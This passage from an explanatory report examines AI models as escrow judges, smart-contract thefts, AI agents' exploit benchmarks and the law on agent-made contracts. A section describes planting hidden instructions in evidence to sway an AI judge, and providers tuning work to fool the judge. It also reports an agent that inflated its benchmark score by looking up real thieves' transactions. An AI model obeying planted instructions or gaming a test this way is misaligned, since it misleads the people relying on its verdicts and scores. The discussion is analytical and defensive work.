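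A contract can require the judge to give written reasons. These may not reflect what produced the verdict, but the losing side can still check them. For example, if the judge writes that a summary never mentions fires, anyone can search the summary for the word.

The last advantage is predictability. If the contract names the model that will judge the work, an honest provider can run that model on a draft to find out whether payment is likely, which it can't do with a jury of strangers.

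### What exists so far

GenLayer's validators, the computers that run its network, each use a language model. One validator proposes a verdict, and the others consult their own models and vote on whether to accept it. A party that disagrees can pay to appeal to a larger panel. Because the panel of models supplies the verdict, it acts as an oracle, although GenLayer advertises the system as working without oracles.

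In July 2026 the GenLayer Foundation and 26 companies launched the Internet Court, an open standard for disputes between agents. The standard combines existing protocols, including ERC-8183 for contracts and x402 for payments, and sends disputes to GenLayer, Kleros or UMA, according to The Sociable's *GenLayer, 26 companies launch Internet Court for AI agent disputes* (2026). The Sociable discloses that the article includes a client of a related company.

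*internetcourt* (2026), an earlier version of the project's instructions for agents listed on the marketplace Heurist, describes how a case works. The parties agree on a statement to be judged, guidelines for judging it and a definition of the evidence. For the retailer, the statement could be "the summary is fair". If both sides later agree on the outcome, the contract settles at once. Otherwise they submit evidence, and a jury of AI models finds for one side or answers "undetermined".

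That March 2026 version ran on a test network, where the money has no value, and the listing showed four installations. According to COIN360, the GenLayer Foundation didn't confirm at the July launch whether rulings would be binding or could directly release money from escrow. Neither the instructions nor The Sociable's report gives the number of real disputes decided.

Circle, the company behind the digital dollar USDC, plans to have AI jurors or arbitrators work alongside human ones on its Arc blockchain, reviewing disputed work and deciding whether to release the payment. The service doesn't exist yet. Chief executive Jeremy Allaire described the plan in an October interview, according to EconoTimes' *Circle CEO Describes Arc Project to Settle AI-Agent Payment Disputes* (2026). Arc itself is live and handled about 500,000 transactions a day at the end of October, according to EconoTimes'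 *Circle Targets More Than 100,000 Transactions Per Second for Arc Payments* (2026). Its section for agents was still only planned in early November, according to EconoTimes' *Circle Launches Managed Payments and Expands AI Agent Marketplace* (2026).

AI models already settle real bets on Delphi, a market platform on the Gensyn network. Whoever opens a market there names the model that will decide it, according to Herald Business' *젠신, 메인넷 출시…AI 정보 시장 플랫폼 ‘델파이’ 운영 개시*. But bets usually concern public events, which a model can look up more easily than it can assess a stranger's work.

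### Limiting what a judge may rely on

*RAILS* (de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan, 2026) proposes that an AI judge should be only one of several checkers, and that its verdict should count only if it rests on good enough evidence. The proposal, from the Toronto company Evolutionairy AI, is a specification, and its examples are invented. A case goes through five steps:

1. The parties turn their agreement into a signed digital object. It lists the task, required and forbidden actions, the tests for acceptance, the checkers, and the rules for the fee and deposit. It also sets a floor, the weakest class of evidence on which the contract may move money.
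2. The provider does the work and submits a bundle of evidence. Each item carries a record of who produced it and who passed it on, and its class is that of the weakest link in this chain.
3. The checkers, which can be programs, AI models or people, examine the bundle separately. Each returns a verdict, a level of confidence and a list of the evidence it relied on.
4. A program ignores any checker that relied on even one item below the floor. It takes a majority vote of the rest, giving more weight to those with better records.
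5. The program sends an instruction to the escrow contract. The payment stays reversible until the time for appeals has passed.

If the evidence is too weak or the checkers' disagreement can't be resolved, the case closes as "unverifiable". The parties then need a rule for who gets the money.

The six classes of evidence run from weakest to strongest, except that neither WIT nor REC outranks the other.

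| Class | What it is | Example from the retailer's job |
|---|---|---|
| SELF | The provider's own statement | "I ran the named model on every review" |
| SIGN | A statement the provider has signed | The same claim, which the provider can no longer deny making |
| WIT | A statement signed by a third party who was present | A marketplace employee who watched the run |
| REC | A signed receipt from an outside system with no interest in the case | A cloud company's record of the computing used |
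| ATT | An attestation from trusted hardware | A chip's record that the named model produced the labels |
| PROOF | A cryptographic proof | A proof of the model run |

If φ is the floor and cls(B) is the class of the evidence B behind a decision, the contract can move money only when

cls(B) ⪰ φ

where ⪰ means "at least as strong as". De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan call this property soundness. As they acknowledge, the proof is immediate, because the rules simply forbid the program to do anything else.

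In the paper's main example, a company pays a coding agent 1,500 dollars to fix a fault that charges customers twice. The agent puts down a 500-dollar deposit, and the contract forbids it to add outside software without approval. It fixes the fault but adds an unapproved library, then reports that there are "no breaking changes". An AI judge accepts the report and passes the work. The judge lists the report among its evidence and the floor is ATT, so the judge's verdict gets no weight. An automatic check finds the library, so the contract pays 1,300 dollars and withholds 200 to cover removing it.

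Excluding the AI judge made less difference than the example suggests. Five of the six checkers passed the work, and without the AI judge the count would still be four to one. The agent lost the 200 dollars because the program let the automatic check decide whether the agent had broken a rule. One of the four remaining passes came from a human reviewer who had read the code changes and missed the library. That verdict counted in full because the changes themselves were ATT evidence.

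A checker can therefore misjudge authentic evidence. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan say that soundness doesn't make verdicts correct. In the retailer's job, the floor would stop a judge from taking the provider's word for which model it ran. It would help much less in judging the summary, because trusted hardware can attest that a file is the one the provider delivered but not that its contents are fair.

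The rule for combining evidence also gives checkers a reason to look at less of it. A verdict based on both a witness and an outside receipt falls to the class SIGN, the strongest class that ranks below both. If the floor is WIT, a checker therefore counts if it relies only on the witness, but not if it also relies on a receipt.

The method depends on checkers listing their evidence honestly, but a language model may be unable to identify what influenced its verdict. A safer rule would count everything the model was shown as evidence. Under that rule, the model judging the summary should never be shown the provider's cover letter.

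RAILS also adjusts the amount of checking to the risk. Its risk score combines the agent's authority, the money at stake, the vagueness of the task, how hard its effects are to undo, the agent's record and the sensitivity of the field. At the lowest level, the provider makes no deposit and is paid immediately after one automatic check. At the highest, several checkers and a person review the work, payment is delayed, and the provider must deposit the full amount at risk. A vague task raises the score even when little money is involved, so checking a small job like the summary could cost more than the job is worth.

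### How often models agree with existing rulings

*Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) is the closest test on real disputes. It covers 259 disputed Polymarket markets that later reached a final result. Five models with web search had to decide each market under its rules, using only information from before UMA's decision. Each model answered three times, and the researchers compared its majority answer with UMA's result.

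| Model | Agreed with UMA's result | Gave the same answer all three times |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 89.6% | 87.6% |
| Qwen Max | 89.2% | 96.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.0% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 71.4% | 86.1% |

These models are no longer the strongest available, so current ones may do better. On the other hand, the researchers enforced the time limit through the prompt, so the models may have had access to some later news.

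The models were much worse at predicting disputes. When given a market's rules and asked whether anyone would later dispute it, the best model was right 57 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The retailer therefore can't rely on a model to identify which clauses will lead to disputes.

The figures in the table measure agreement with the token holders' vote, which may have been wrong. Suppose the token holders were right in 95 percent of these disputes. A model that agreed with them 90 percent of the time could be anywhere from 85 percent accurate, if it repeated all their mistakes, to 95 percent accurate, if it avoided them all.

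Even this range has no clear meaning when the judgement is contested. In the dispute over Zelensky's suit, for example, a model that answers "Yes" counts as wrong only because the voters said "No". People's own disagreement also limits what such scores can show. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2023), Zheng and colleagues had people and GPT-4 compare pairs of chatbot answers. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with the people 85 percent of the time, while the people agreed with each other 81 percent.

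Consistency is easier to measure because it doesn't require knowing the right answer. In the same study, GPT-4 kept its verdict only 65 percent of the time when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers. A judge whose verdict changes with the order of the submissions is unreliable under any definition of fairness. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan list other biases, including favoring long answers and the model's own writing.

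A marketplace could also test a judge by taking summaries that every careful reader accepts and deleting the sentence about fires from some of them. It would then measure how often the judge accepts the damaged summaries and how often it rejects the intact ones. These two error rates determine whether any deposit can work. Good results would be weak evidence of how the judge handles summaries that careful readers disagree about.

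### Nine judges that make the same mistakes

Kota tested whether a panel of models does better than a single model, using 1,189 questions from Kalshi whose outcomes the exchange's staff had settled. For each question, three models, from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta, received the same articles, up to ten in total, and had to answer "yes" or "no".

Individually, the models were right 81.2 to 82.4 percent of the time. A majority vote was right 82.9 percent of the time, and a vote weighted by the models' confidence 83.4 percent. If the models' mistakes had been unrelated, the majority would have been right about 91 percent of the time. But when the DeepSeek model was wrong, the Meta model was also wrong in 77 percent of cases.

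A standard formula shows what such overlap does to a panel. Let ρ be the correlation between any two judges' errors, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err together. Averaging the votes of n equally reliable judges then removes only as much random error as averaging this many independent votes:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.5) = 1.8 independent judges. Adding more judges cannot raise this above 1 / ρ, which is 2 when the correlation ρ is 0.5. In Kota's study the three correlations ranged from 0.53 to 0.69 and averaged about 0.6, so the three models were worth about 1.4 independent ones.

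The chance of a wrong verdict depends on how the judges' errors overlap, so the formula doesn't give it directly. Suppose each judge is right 80 percent of the time. Suppose also that in half of all cases they all give the same answer, as if they were one judge, and in the other half they err independently. The correlation between their errors is then 0.5.

| Number of judges | Equivalent independent votes | Majority wrong, with this overlap | Majority wrong, with unrelated errors |
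|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 15% | 10% |
| 9 | 1.8 | 11% | 2% |
| No limit | 2 | 10% | 0% |

An appeal from nine models to a hundred would barely help in this case. Models from different companies help only if they fail on different questions. The evidence they receive also matters. One of Kota's questions was whether the S&P 500 index had passed a certain level. It had, but the articles given to the models contained only old forecasts, and all three models answered "no" because they saw no report of it. Judges that searched separately might have found a report, and a judge that could answer "undetermined" could have declined to guess.

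The panel was right 88 percent of the time when its three models agreed, compared with 58 percent when they split. Kota therefore suggests sending split or low-confidence verdicts to people. On the 47 percent of questions where the models agreed and were confident, they were right 97.9 percent of the time. If the retailer's disputes followed the same pattern and a human ruling cost 30 dollars, the average cost of human rulings would be about 16 dollars per dispute.

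Sending only split verdicts to people would miss many errors. Kota's figures imply that the models were unanimous on 114 of the 203 questions that the majority vote got wrong. Unanimity is even weaker evidence of a sound verdict on the summary, because models with similar training may favor the same kinds of summary.

Accuracy fell to 76.1 percent when the models could read each other's reasoning. Kota blames confident models that persuaded others to abandon correct answers. But the models changed only 88 of 3,567 answers, 45 for the worse and 43 for the better, which can't explain a loss of about 80 questions. Answers on which all three models agreed from the start were already less accurate in the debate version, perhaps because the prompts were different. The study is therefore weak evidence on whether judges should confer.

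### Work written to please the judge

A provider can test bad work on an AI judge before submitting it, just as it can with an AI checker. Suppose the judge wrongly passes one slanted draft in ten, and the provider can produce such drafts almost for free. If the provider tests up to 20 drafts on the same model, stopping when one passes, it has an 88 percent chance of finding one that passes. At 60 cents a test, it would spend about 5 dollars on average, less than half of what an honest summary costs.

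If a provider tests its drafts on an AI judge, the judge's measured error rate is a poor guide to how often it will err on that provider's work. A panel of judges has the same weakness. A provider that tests its drafts on every member will look for faults that all of them miss, so the members' errors will overlap far more than they did on ordinary questions.

One remedy is to keep the provider from knowing exactly which models will judge its work. The contract could publish the criteria and a list of eligible models, then draw the judges at random after the provider submits. RAILS rotates its checkers, mainly to prevent collusion. Tomašev and colleagues propose withholding details of how a market is monitored from the agents in it. Such measures make payment less predictable for honest providers. They may also fail, because a draft that fools one model may fool others.

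The retailer can also send a critic, as in a debate, because the provider can't test its draft against an objection it hasn't seen. But the experiments on debate showed that a critic can exploit the judge's weaknesses too.

### Instructions hidden in the evidence

A language model receives both its instructions and its evidence as text, and it can mistake one for the other. Tomašev and colleagues describe attackers who place instructions in a web page or database so that an agent will follow them when it retrieves the data. A model acting as a judge is especially vulnerable because the people who supply its evidence stand to gain or lose money from the verdict. In the retailer's job, the planted instructions could be in the summary, the code or a customer's review.

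Their remedy is to filter what goes into the model and monitor what comes out. A marketplace could also convert every file to plain visible text, have a separate model look for passages addressed to the judge, and give the judge no tools and only a few permitted answers. A successful attack would then decide one case but could not make the judge do anything else. The filter may still miss some attacks. The evidence floor in RAILS can exclude a provider's covering statement, but the judge still has to read the work itself.

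A contract could make any party that plants such text lose automatically. Enforcing this would require identifying who planted it, since the retailer could put an instruction in a review and blame the provider. If the contract recorded a hash of the reviews when the parties signed, they could at least tell whether the text was already in the retailer's files or appeared later. The text might still have come from a customer with no part in the dispute.

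### A judge that changes after signing

The company that runs the judge may update or withdraw the model after the parties sign a contract but before a dispute arises. The new version may give a different verdict on the same summary. A party that notices the change could time its challenge to get the version it prefers.

The contract can prevent this by naming an open model and recording a hash of its weights, along with the prompt, the settings and the rules for selecting evidence. The run must also be reproducible, as in a verification game. Gensyn, the company behind the Verde system, offers reproducible runs for the models that settle bets on Delphi. The company states in Blockworks' *Gensyn Token Transparency Filing* that its software gives bit-for-bit identical results on any supported hardware. Each decision comes with a receipt that anyone can use to rerun the judge.

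A receipt can't show that the verdict was fair. Keeping the judge model fixed also lets a provider tune its work to the judge by practising on an exact copy. Drawing the judge from a list of fixed models after the provider submits its work reduces this problem without letting anyone change the models.

The retailer's job takes a few days, so a fixed judge is unlikely to go out of date. Over a two-year contract, people may discover many ways to fool the model, while better judges become available. The parties could agree at the start to replace the judge only with a model that does better on a fixed set of test cases, and to use the new model only for work the provider hasn't yet begun.

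## Faulty contracts and recourse to law

Even a perfect judge is no help if the contract holding the money is flawed. The network runs the flawed code exactly as written and records a theft as an ordinary payment.

### Code as law

In spring 2016, investors put ether worth about $150 million into The DAO, a fund on Ethereum with no managers. The investors were to vote on which projects to back, and a smart contract held the money. The fund's terms gave the code priority over any description of it in ordinary language.

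On 17 June, someone used a flaw in the withdrawal code to collect the same share of the fund repeatedly, moving out about 3.6 million ether, worth more than 50 million dollars. In an open letter, someone claiming to be the attacker argued that the withdrawals were legitimate because the code allowed them. The fund's own terms made this argument hard to rebut.

Another rule in the contract stopped the attacker from spending the ether for several weeks. In that time Ethereum's developers wrote software that moved the fund's ether to a contract from which investors could reclaim it, and on 20 July most of the network adopted the change. A minority refused, on the principle that "code is law", and kept running the old version. That version is now called Ethereum Classic, and the attacker's withdrawal still stands on it.

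The people who run a network can overrule its code if they care enough. They did so in 2016 because The DAO held about a seventh of all the ether in existence. For the retailer's 100-dollar job, the code's result stands unless a court or someone with special powers over the contract intervenes.

TrueBit, the project that built a verification game for strangers, also suffered a theft that nobody reversed. On 8 January 2026 an attacker took 8,535 ether, worth about 26 million dollars, from the contract that sold TrueBit's token. According to CertiK's *Truebit Incident Analysis*, the contract did not check whether a number had grown too large for the space set aside for it, and the attacker used this to create tokens for nothing and exchange them for ether. A second attacker took another 224,000 dollars. Protos' *Legacy DeFi platforms lose $27M as hacking spree continues into 2026* (2026) reported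 that the flaw had existed since the contract's launch almost five years earlier. The contract had once held about 140 million dollars.

TrueBit's own verification game would not have caught the error. The contract correctly executed code that produced the wrong price, so a referee that re-ran the step would have confirmed that price.

### What AI agents can do to a flawed contract

Several projects with old code lost money in the weeks before the TrueBit theft, which led to speculation that thieves were using AI to search forgotten contracts. Nobody has shown that AI was used in the TrueBit theft, but agents can do this kind of search.

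In a December 2025 study for Anthropic, Xiao, Killian and colleagues gave ten models simulated copies of 405 contracts that thieves had exploited since 2020. With up to eight attempts per contract, the models between them took money from 207. Some models' training data may have included accounts of the older thefts. Claude Opus 4.5 took money from 13 of the 20 contracts that thieves exploited after its training data ended.

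The researchers also had two models search 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. The models found two new flaws, together worth $3,694. GPT-5's search cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract, so it barely made a profit. The researchers had no way to contact the developer of one of the two contracts, and four days later a real attacker found the same flaw and took about $1,000.

Later tests also measured whether AI agents could repair flaws. In February 2026, OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm released EVMbench, which contains 120 flaws from 40 security audits. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities*, the best model exploited 72 percent of the flaws in its test and repaired 41.5 percent. OpenZeppelin (2026), which audits contracts, objected that at least four flaws labelled as severe could not be exploited in practice.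 In *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026) tested agents on 22 thefts that were too recent to be in any model's training data. The agents often found the flaw, but none of 110 attempts produced a profitable attack. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test built from 541 past thefts.

| Test, with the best score in each column | Finding the flaw | Exploiting it | Repairing it |
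|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues, 20 recent thefts | Not scored | 65% | Not tested |
| EVMbench, 120 flaws from audits | 45.6% | 72% | 41.5% |
| Peng, Wu and Zhou, 22 recent thefts | 65% | 0% | Not tested |
| Huang and colleagues, 541 past thefts | 37.5% | 43.7% | 23.4% |

The exploitation scores differ so much partly because the studies tested agents differently. The agents in the Anthropic study started with a large balance and the contract's source code, while those in Peng, Wu and Zhou's study had to gather what they needed themselves. Huang and colleagues score an agent by the average share of the original thief's profit that it took.

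Copying also inflates some scores. *Can AI agents actually pull off DeFi exploits?*, by the investment firm a16z crypto, describes the firm's test of an agent that wrote profitable attacks for 10 of 20 past thefts. The agent had looked up the real thief's transactions, and after the researchers blocked those lookups, it succeeded on 2. Metaverse Post's *When AI Agent Finds The Bug But Can't Break The System* reports that the agent reached 70 percent with written guidance on common types of attack, though the researchers had drawn that guidance from the same 20 thefts.

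In *Beyond Copying* (October 2026), Peng, Huang and colleagues changed the conditions around known flaws in smart contracts so that the published attacks no longer worked without modification. This cut the success rate of agents that had the published answers by an average of 10.9 percentage points across finding, exploiting and repairing flaws. Two of the better models found about 35 percent of the flaws in the altered and unaltered contracts combined.

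These scores probably understate what the best models can do now, because none of the tests included Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* judged that model's release to be a big jump in AI's ability to exploit weaknesses in code.

Repair lags behind attack because a repair has to block the theft and leave everything else working. Better models will only partly remove this difficulty. In the test by Huang and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro's repairs blocked 98.9 percent of the attacks, but only 1.1 percent of the repairs also let ordinary transactions through. A repair that blocks ordinary transactions would prevent an escrow contract from paying anyone.

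Many contracts cannot be repaired after launch. Of the 541 in that test, only 153 had a design that lets someone replace the code.

### What this means for money in escrow

The Anthropic study gives a rough idea of which escrow contracts are worth attacking. Its search found two flaws in 2,849 contracts, or 0.07 percent. If escrow contracts are flawed equally often, and a thief who finds a flaw can take everything, searching a contract that holds only the retailer's $100 would earn 7 cents on average and cost $1.22. The same search of a contract that holds $1 million for 10,000 such jobs would earn about $700 on average.

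Giving each job its own contract offers little protection if the contracts are all copies of the same code, such as a popular standard, because they share any flaw. After the first theft, the attack is on the public ledger for anyone to reuse, as automated programs did with the attack on TrueBit.

A marketplace should run the same search several times, with different models, before it accepts any money, since the search is cheap. But the search misses a third or more of the flaws, so passing it doesn't show that a contract is safe, and an attacker can search the same code again every few months with a better model. Szabo's limit on vending machines is that the coins inside must be worth less than it costs to break in, so as break-ins get cheaper, a contract can safely hold less. The simplest response is to cap the total that any one contract holds and to pay out quickly.

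An upgradeable contract can be repaired, but whoever can replace its code can also rewrite its rules or take the money. One compromise lets an administrator stop new jobs immediately but delays any code change until the open jobs have settled. That delay may be too long if the flaw is already public.

Suppose a thief empties the escrow after the provider has delivered good work. Neither side has broken its promise, and the code has no rule about who bears the loss. A court would look to the parties' terms to decide whether the retailer settled its debt by paying into escrow or still owes 100 dollars.

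### Whom an agent's agreement binds

A court also needs somebody to hold to the agreement. An AI agent has no legal personality, but that doesn't make its agreements void. In the United States, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which most states have adopted, recognises contracts formed between two automated systems even if no person reviewed them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* points out that such contracts could bind the user the agent acted for.

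UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for trade law, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024. It provides that a contract is not invalid merely because no person reviewed each step, and that its terms can be written in computer code. The parties can agree on how to attribute an automated system's actions. If they haven't, the actions are attributed to the person who used the system to carry them out. A party can't rely on an action by the other party's system if the other party could not reasonably have expected the action and the first party knew or should have known that. A model law is a template that binds nobody until a country enacts it.

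Older law offers other ways to hold an owner to its agent's deals. If the retailer authorised its agent to spend up to 100 dollars, it is bound by a deal within that limit. If it led the provider to believe that the limit was higher, it may also be bound by a deal above the actual limit. If it learns of an unauthorised deal and keeps the benefit, it may have ratified the deal. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Agentic Commerce Is Coming* (2026) describes ratification as one way companies could become bound by contracts their agents negotiated.

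Courts have hardly tested any of this on AI agents. As of October 2025, they had not yet applied the common law of agency to autonomous AI systems, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025). A more recent US ruling involving the AI company Perplexity concerned access to websites. According to FBT Gibbons' *AI Agents Are Starting to Act Inside the Transaction*, it suggests that an agent's maker, and perhaps its user, could be liable under hacking laws if the agent keeps using a shop's site after the shop has told it to stop. The ruling doesn't settle whether an agent's purchase binds its owner.

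Owners have had little success blaming their software. When Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about fares, the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument in 2024 and treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website. Gilbert + Tobin's *Agentic commerce* compares the case with *Quoine v B2C2*, in which the defendant also argued that a program was more than a tool, but for the opposite purpose.

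Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, and B2C2 traded on it through a program. B2C2's programmer had set a default price of 10 bitcoin per ether for times when the program lacked market data. In April 2017 a fault on the exchange cut off its outside price data, and the program then sold about 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoin, roughly 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, although its terms called completed trades irreversible, and B2C2 sued.

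Quoine argued that the trades were void because the buyers had made a mistake about the price and B2C2 knew it. Since no person at B2C2 had taken part in the trades, the court had to decide whose knowledge counted. In 2020 Singapore's Court of Appeal held that the programmer's knowledge counted, from when he wrote the program until the trades. He had not expected anyone to trade at the default price by mistake, so the contracts stood and Quoine was liable for breaking them. One of the five judges dissented. He thought it was enough that any honest trader who saw the prices would have known at once that something had gone badly wrong.

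The program in that case was deterministic and did what its programmer had specified, so it made sense to ask what he had in mind. A language model may accept an absurd price for reasons that nobody programmed into it, and its developer may never have heard of the trade. The dissenting judge's test and UNCITRAL's rule on unexpected actions would be easier to apply to such an agent, because under both, what a party should have known also matters.

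A 2025 US case shows that courts don't always treat an exploit as a crime. Avraham Eisenberg had taken about $110 million from Mango Markets, a trading platform run by smart contracts, by driving up the price of a token and borrowing against it. A jury convicted him of fraud, but the judge threw out the convictions, in part because prosecutors had not proved that he deceived the platform, since it let anyone borrow automatically and had no terms forbidding what he did. Marketplace operators who want the law's help should therefore state their rules in words as well as code.

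### Remedies that a smart contract lacks

**Mistake** is the most obvious reason to go to court. Suppose the retailer's agent confuses two currencies and locks up 10,000 dollars for the 100-dollar job. The evaluator approves the work, and the contract pays the full amount. A court could order the provider to return the excess, at least if the provider knew about the error. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act lets individuals cancel some automated transactions if the system gave them no chance to prevent or correct an error, but the retailer is a company, so it would have to rely on the general law of mistake.

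A valid signature doesn't show whether the signer was under **duress**. If a client refuses to approve finished work unless the provider returns 90 dollars, the escrow contract records only an approval and a separate payment. A court can set aside an agreement that one side obtained through illegitimate pressure. But the law allows hard bargaining, so the provider would have to prove that the client's pressure was illegitimate.

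**Partial performance** is a problem for any contract that can only pay or refund in full. Suppose the provider delivers the code, a fair summary and 9,900 of the 10,000 labels it promised. The evaluator rejects the job because of the missing labels, and the retailer gets its 100 dollars back and keeps the work. Many legal systems would require a client that keeps nearly complete work to pay the price minus the cost of finishing it. Computing the missing labels would cost less than a cent, so the provider would receive almost the whole fee.

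**Damages above the deposit** matter most when a cheap job causes an expensive loss. If the summary leaves out the three reviews about chargers that caught fire, and the retailer keeps selling the charger, the harm could reach 50,000 dollars. The escrow contract can transfer only the fee and the deposit, which total 600 dollars in the earlier example. A court can award the rest from the owner's other assets if the loss was foreseeable and the parties' terms don't cap liability, though commercial terms often do.

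The law can also limit the size of a deposit. Courts in many common-law countries refuse to enforce a penalty out of all proportion to the interest it protects. A provider that forfeits 500 dollars over a 100-dollar job could argue that the forfeit is such a penalty. The retailer would answer that it catches only one breach in ten and needs a deposit of that size to deter the others. This reasoning is economically sound, but a judge who compares the forfeit with the loss from one breach may not accept it.

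None of these remedies changes the ledger. A court orders a person or company to pay, and punishes those who refuse. If the money is a digital dollar such as USDC, a court may also be able to order its issuer to freeze the balance.

### Putting the terms on record

To get any of these remedies, a party has to show what the two agents agreed to. On 24 June 2026, the American Arbitration Association, which provides private dispute resolution, and the blockchain company Integra Ledger launched the Legal Context Protocol, an open standard for recording such agreements. Google, IBM and Circle are among its founding contributors.

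According to Legal Context Protocol's *The Standard*, a business has to do only one thing, which is to publish a small file at a fixed address on its website with a link to its terms. The other parts are optional. With all of them in place, the retailer's job would go as follows:

1. The provider quotes its price along with a hash of its terms.
2. The retailer's agent downloads the terms, computes the hash itself and stops if the two differ.
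3. It signs the hash, saves a copy of the terms and pays. The hash goes on record with the payment.
4. If a dispute arises, either side can show its copy, and anyone can check it against the recorded hash.

The terms can name the governing law and who will hear disputes. According to a worked example for the Legal Context Protocol, if the terms name an arbitration body, courts in over 170 countries can enforce its award under the New York Convention, an arbitration treaty. No blockchain is necessary. The research firm Four Pillars sees the standard as a retreat from "code is law" because it uses code to direct agents' disputes back to courts and arbitrators.

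The record proves which document the parties used but leaves most of the legal questions open. The American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* says the standard "does not make an agreement enforceable". Legal Context Protocol's *Appendix E* adds that a signature doesn't establish the agent's authority to sign, and that consumer law can override terms both sides accepted. It also notes that if an agent buys from a site that merely posts its terms, no binding ruling decides whether the agent's owner has accepted them. The standard can't settle what a term such as "a fair summary" means.

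Perhaps few businesses will adopt it. Four Pillars points out that nothing requires them to, that it helps only in the occasional dispute, and that large payment protocols could add the same feature. OpenAI, Stripe and Coinbase, which lead some of those protocols, are not founding contributors.

### When going to law is worthwhile

Bridget McCormack, president of the American Arbitration Association, and the law professor David Hoffman expect courts to apply existing doctrines to AI agents whether or not anyone prepares for it. The association's *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?* summarises their argument that the results will probably be costly, fragmented and unpredictable. The association has an interest in this prediction because it sells an alternative to courts, but the prediction is plausible given how few rulings exist.

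Suppose a claim costs the retailer 500 dollars in fees and staff time and has an 80 percent chance of recovering the loss. Suing is then worthwhile only for losses above 625 dollars. The escrow contract's decision on the 100-dollar fee is therefore final in practice, even if it is wrong. Suing is clearly worthwhile for the 50,000 dollars of harm from the charger, and no deposit that a provider would accept could replace a lawsuit.

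Small losses can also add up, because an agent that makes an error once may repeat it in thousands of transactions. Consumer Finance Monitor expects this to lead to class actions. If a provider invents labels for 1,000 clients at 100 dollars each, a joint claim would be worth 100,000 dollars. Cheaper procedures would also make smaller claims worth bringing. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for certain types of case, according to Mayer Brown's *AI Arbitrators Have Now Arrived (At Least in Some Cases)!* (2025).

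Recourse to law also weakens one of the main benefits of escrow, because a provider that has received its fee may have to defend it months later. A client with more money can also threaten to sue to gain bargaining power. The parties can limit these problems by agreeing that the evaluator's decision is final, and courts often respect such clauses, except in cases such as fraud. But these clauses also prevent clients with real complaints about a careless evaluator from suing.

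Smart contracts are most useful when a client knows only the other side's cryptographic key, but the law is hardest to use in these cases because the client doesn't know whom to sue. A marketplace could ask each agent's owner for a verified identity and keep it sealed unless an arbitrator rules against the agent. Owners who refused could still trade, but they would have to put down larger deposits, because their clients could recover nothing beyond what the contract holds.
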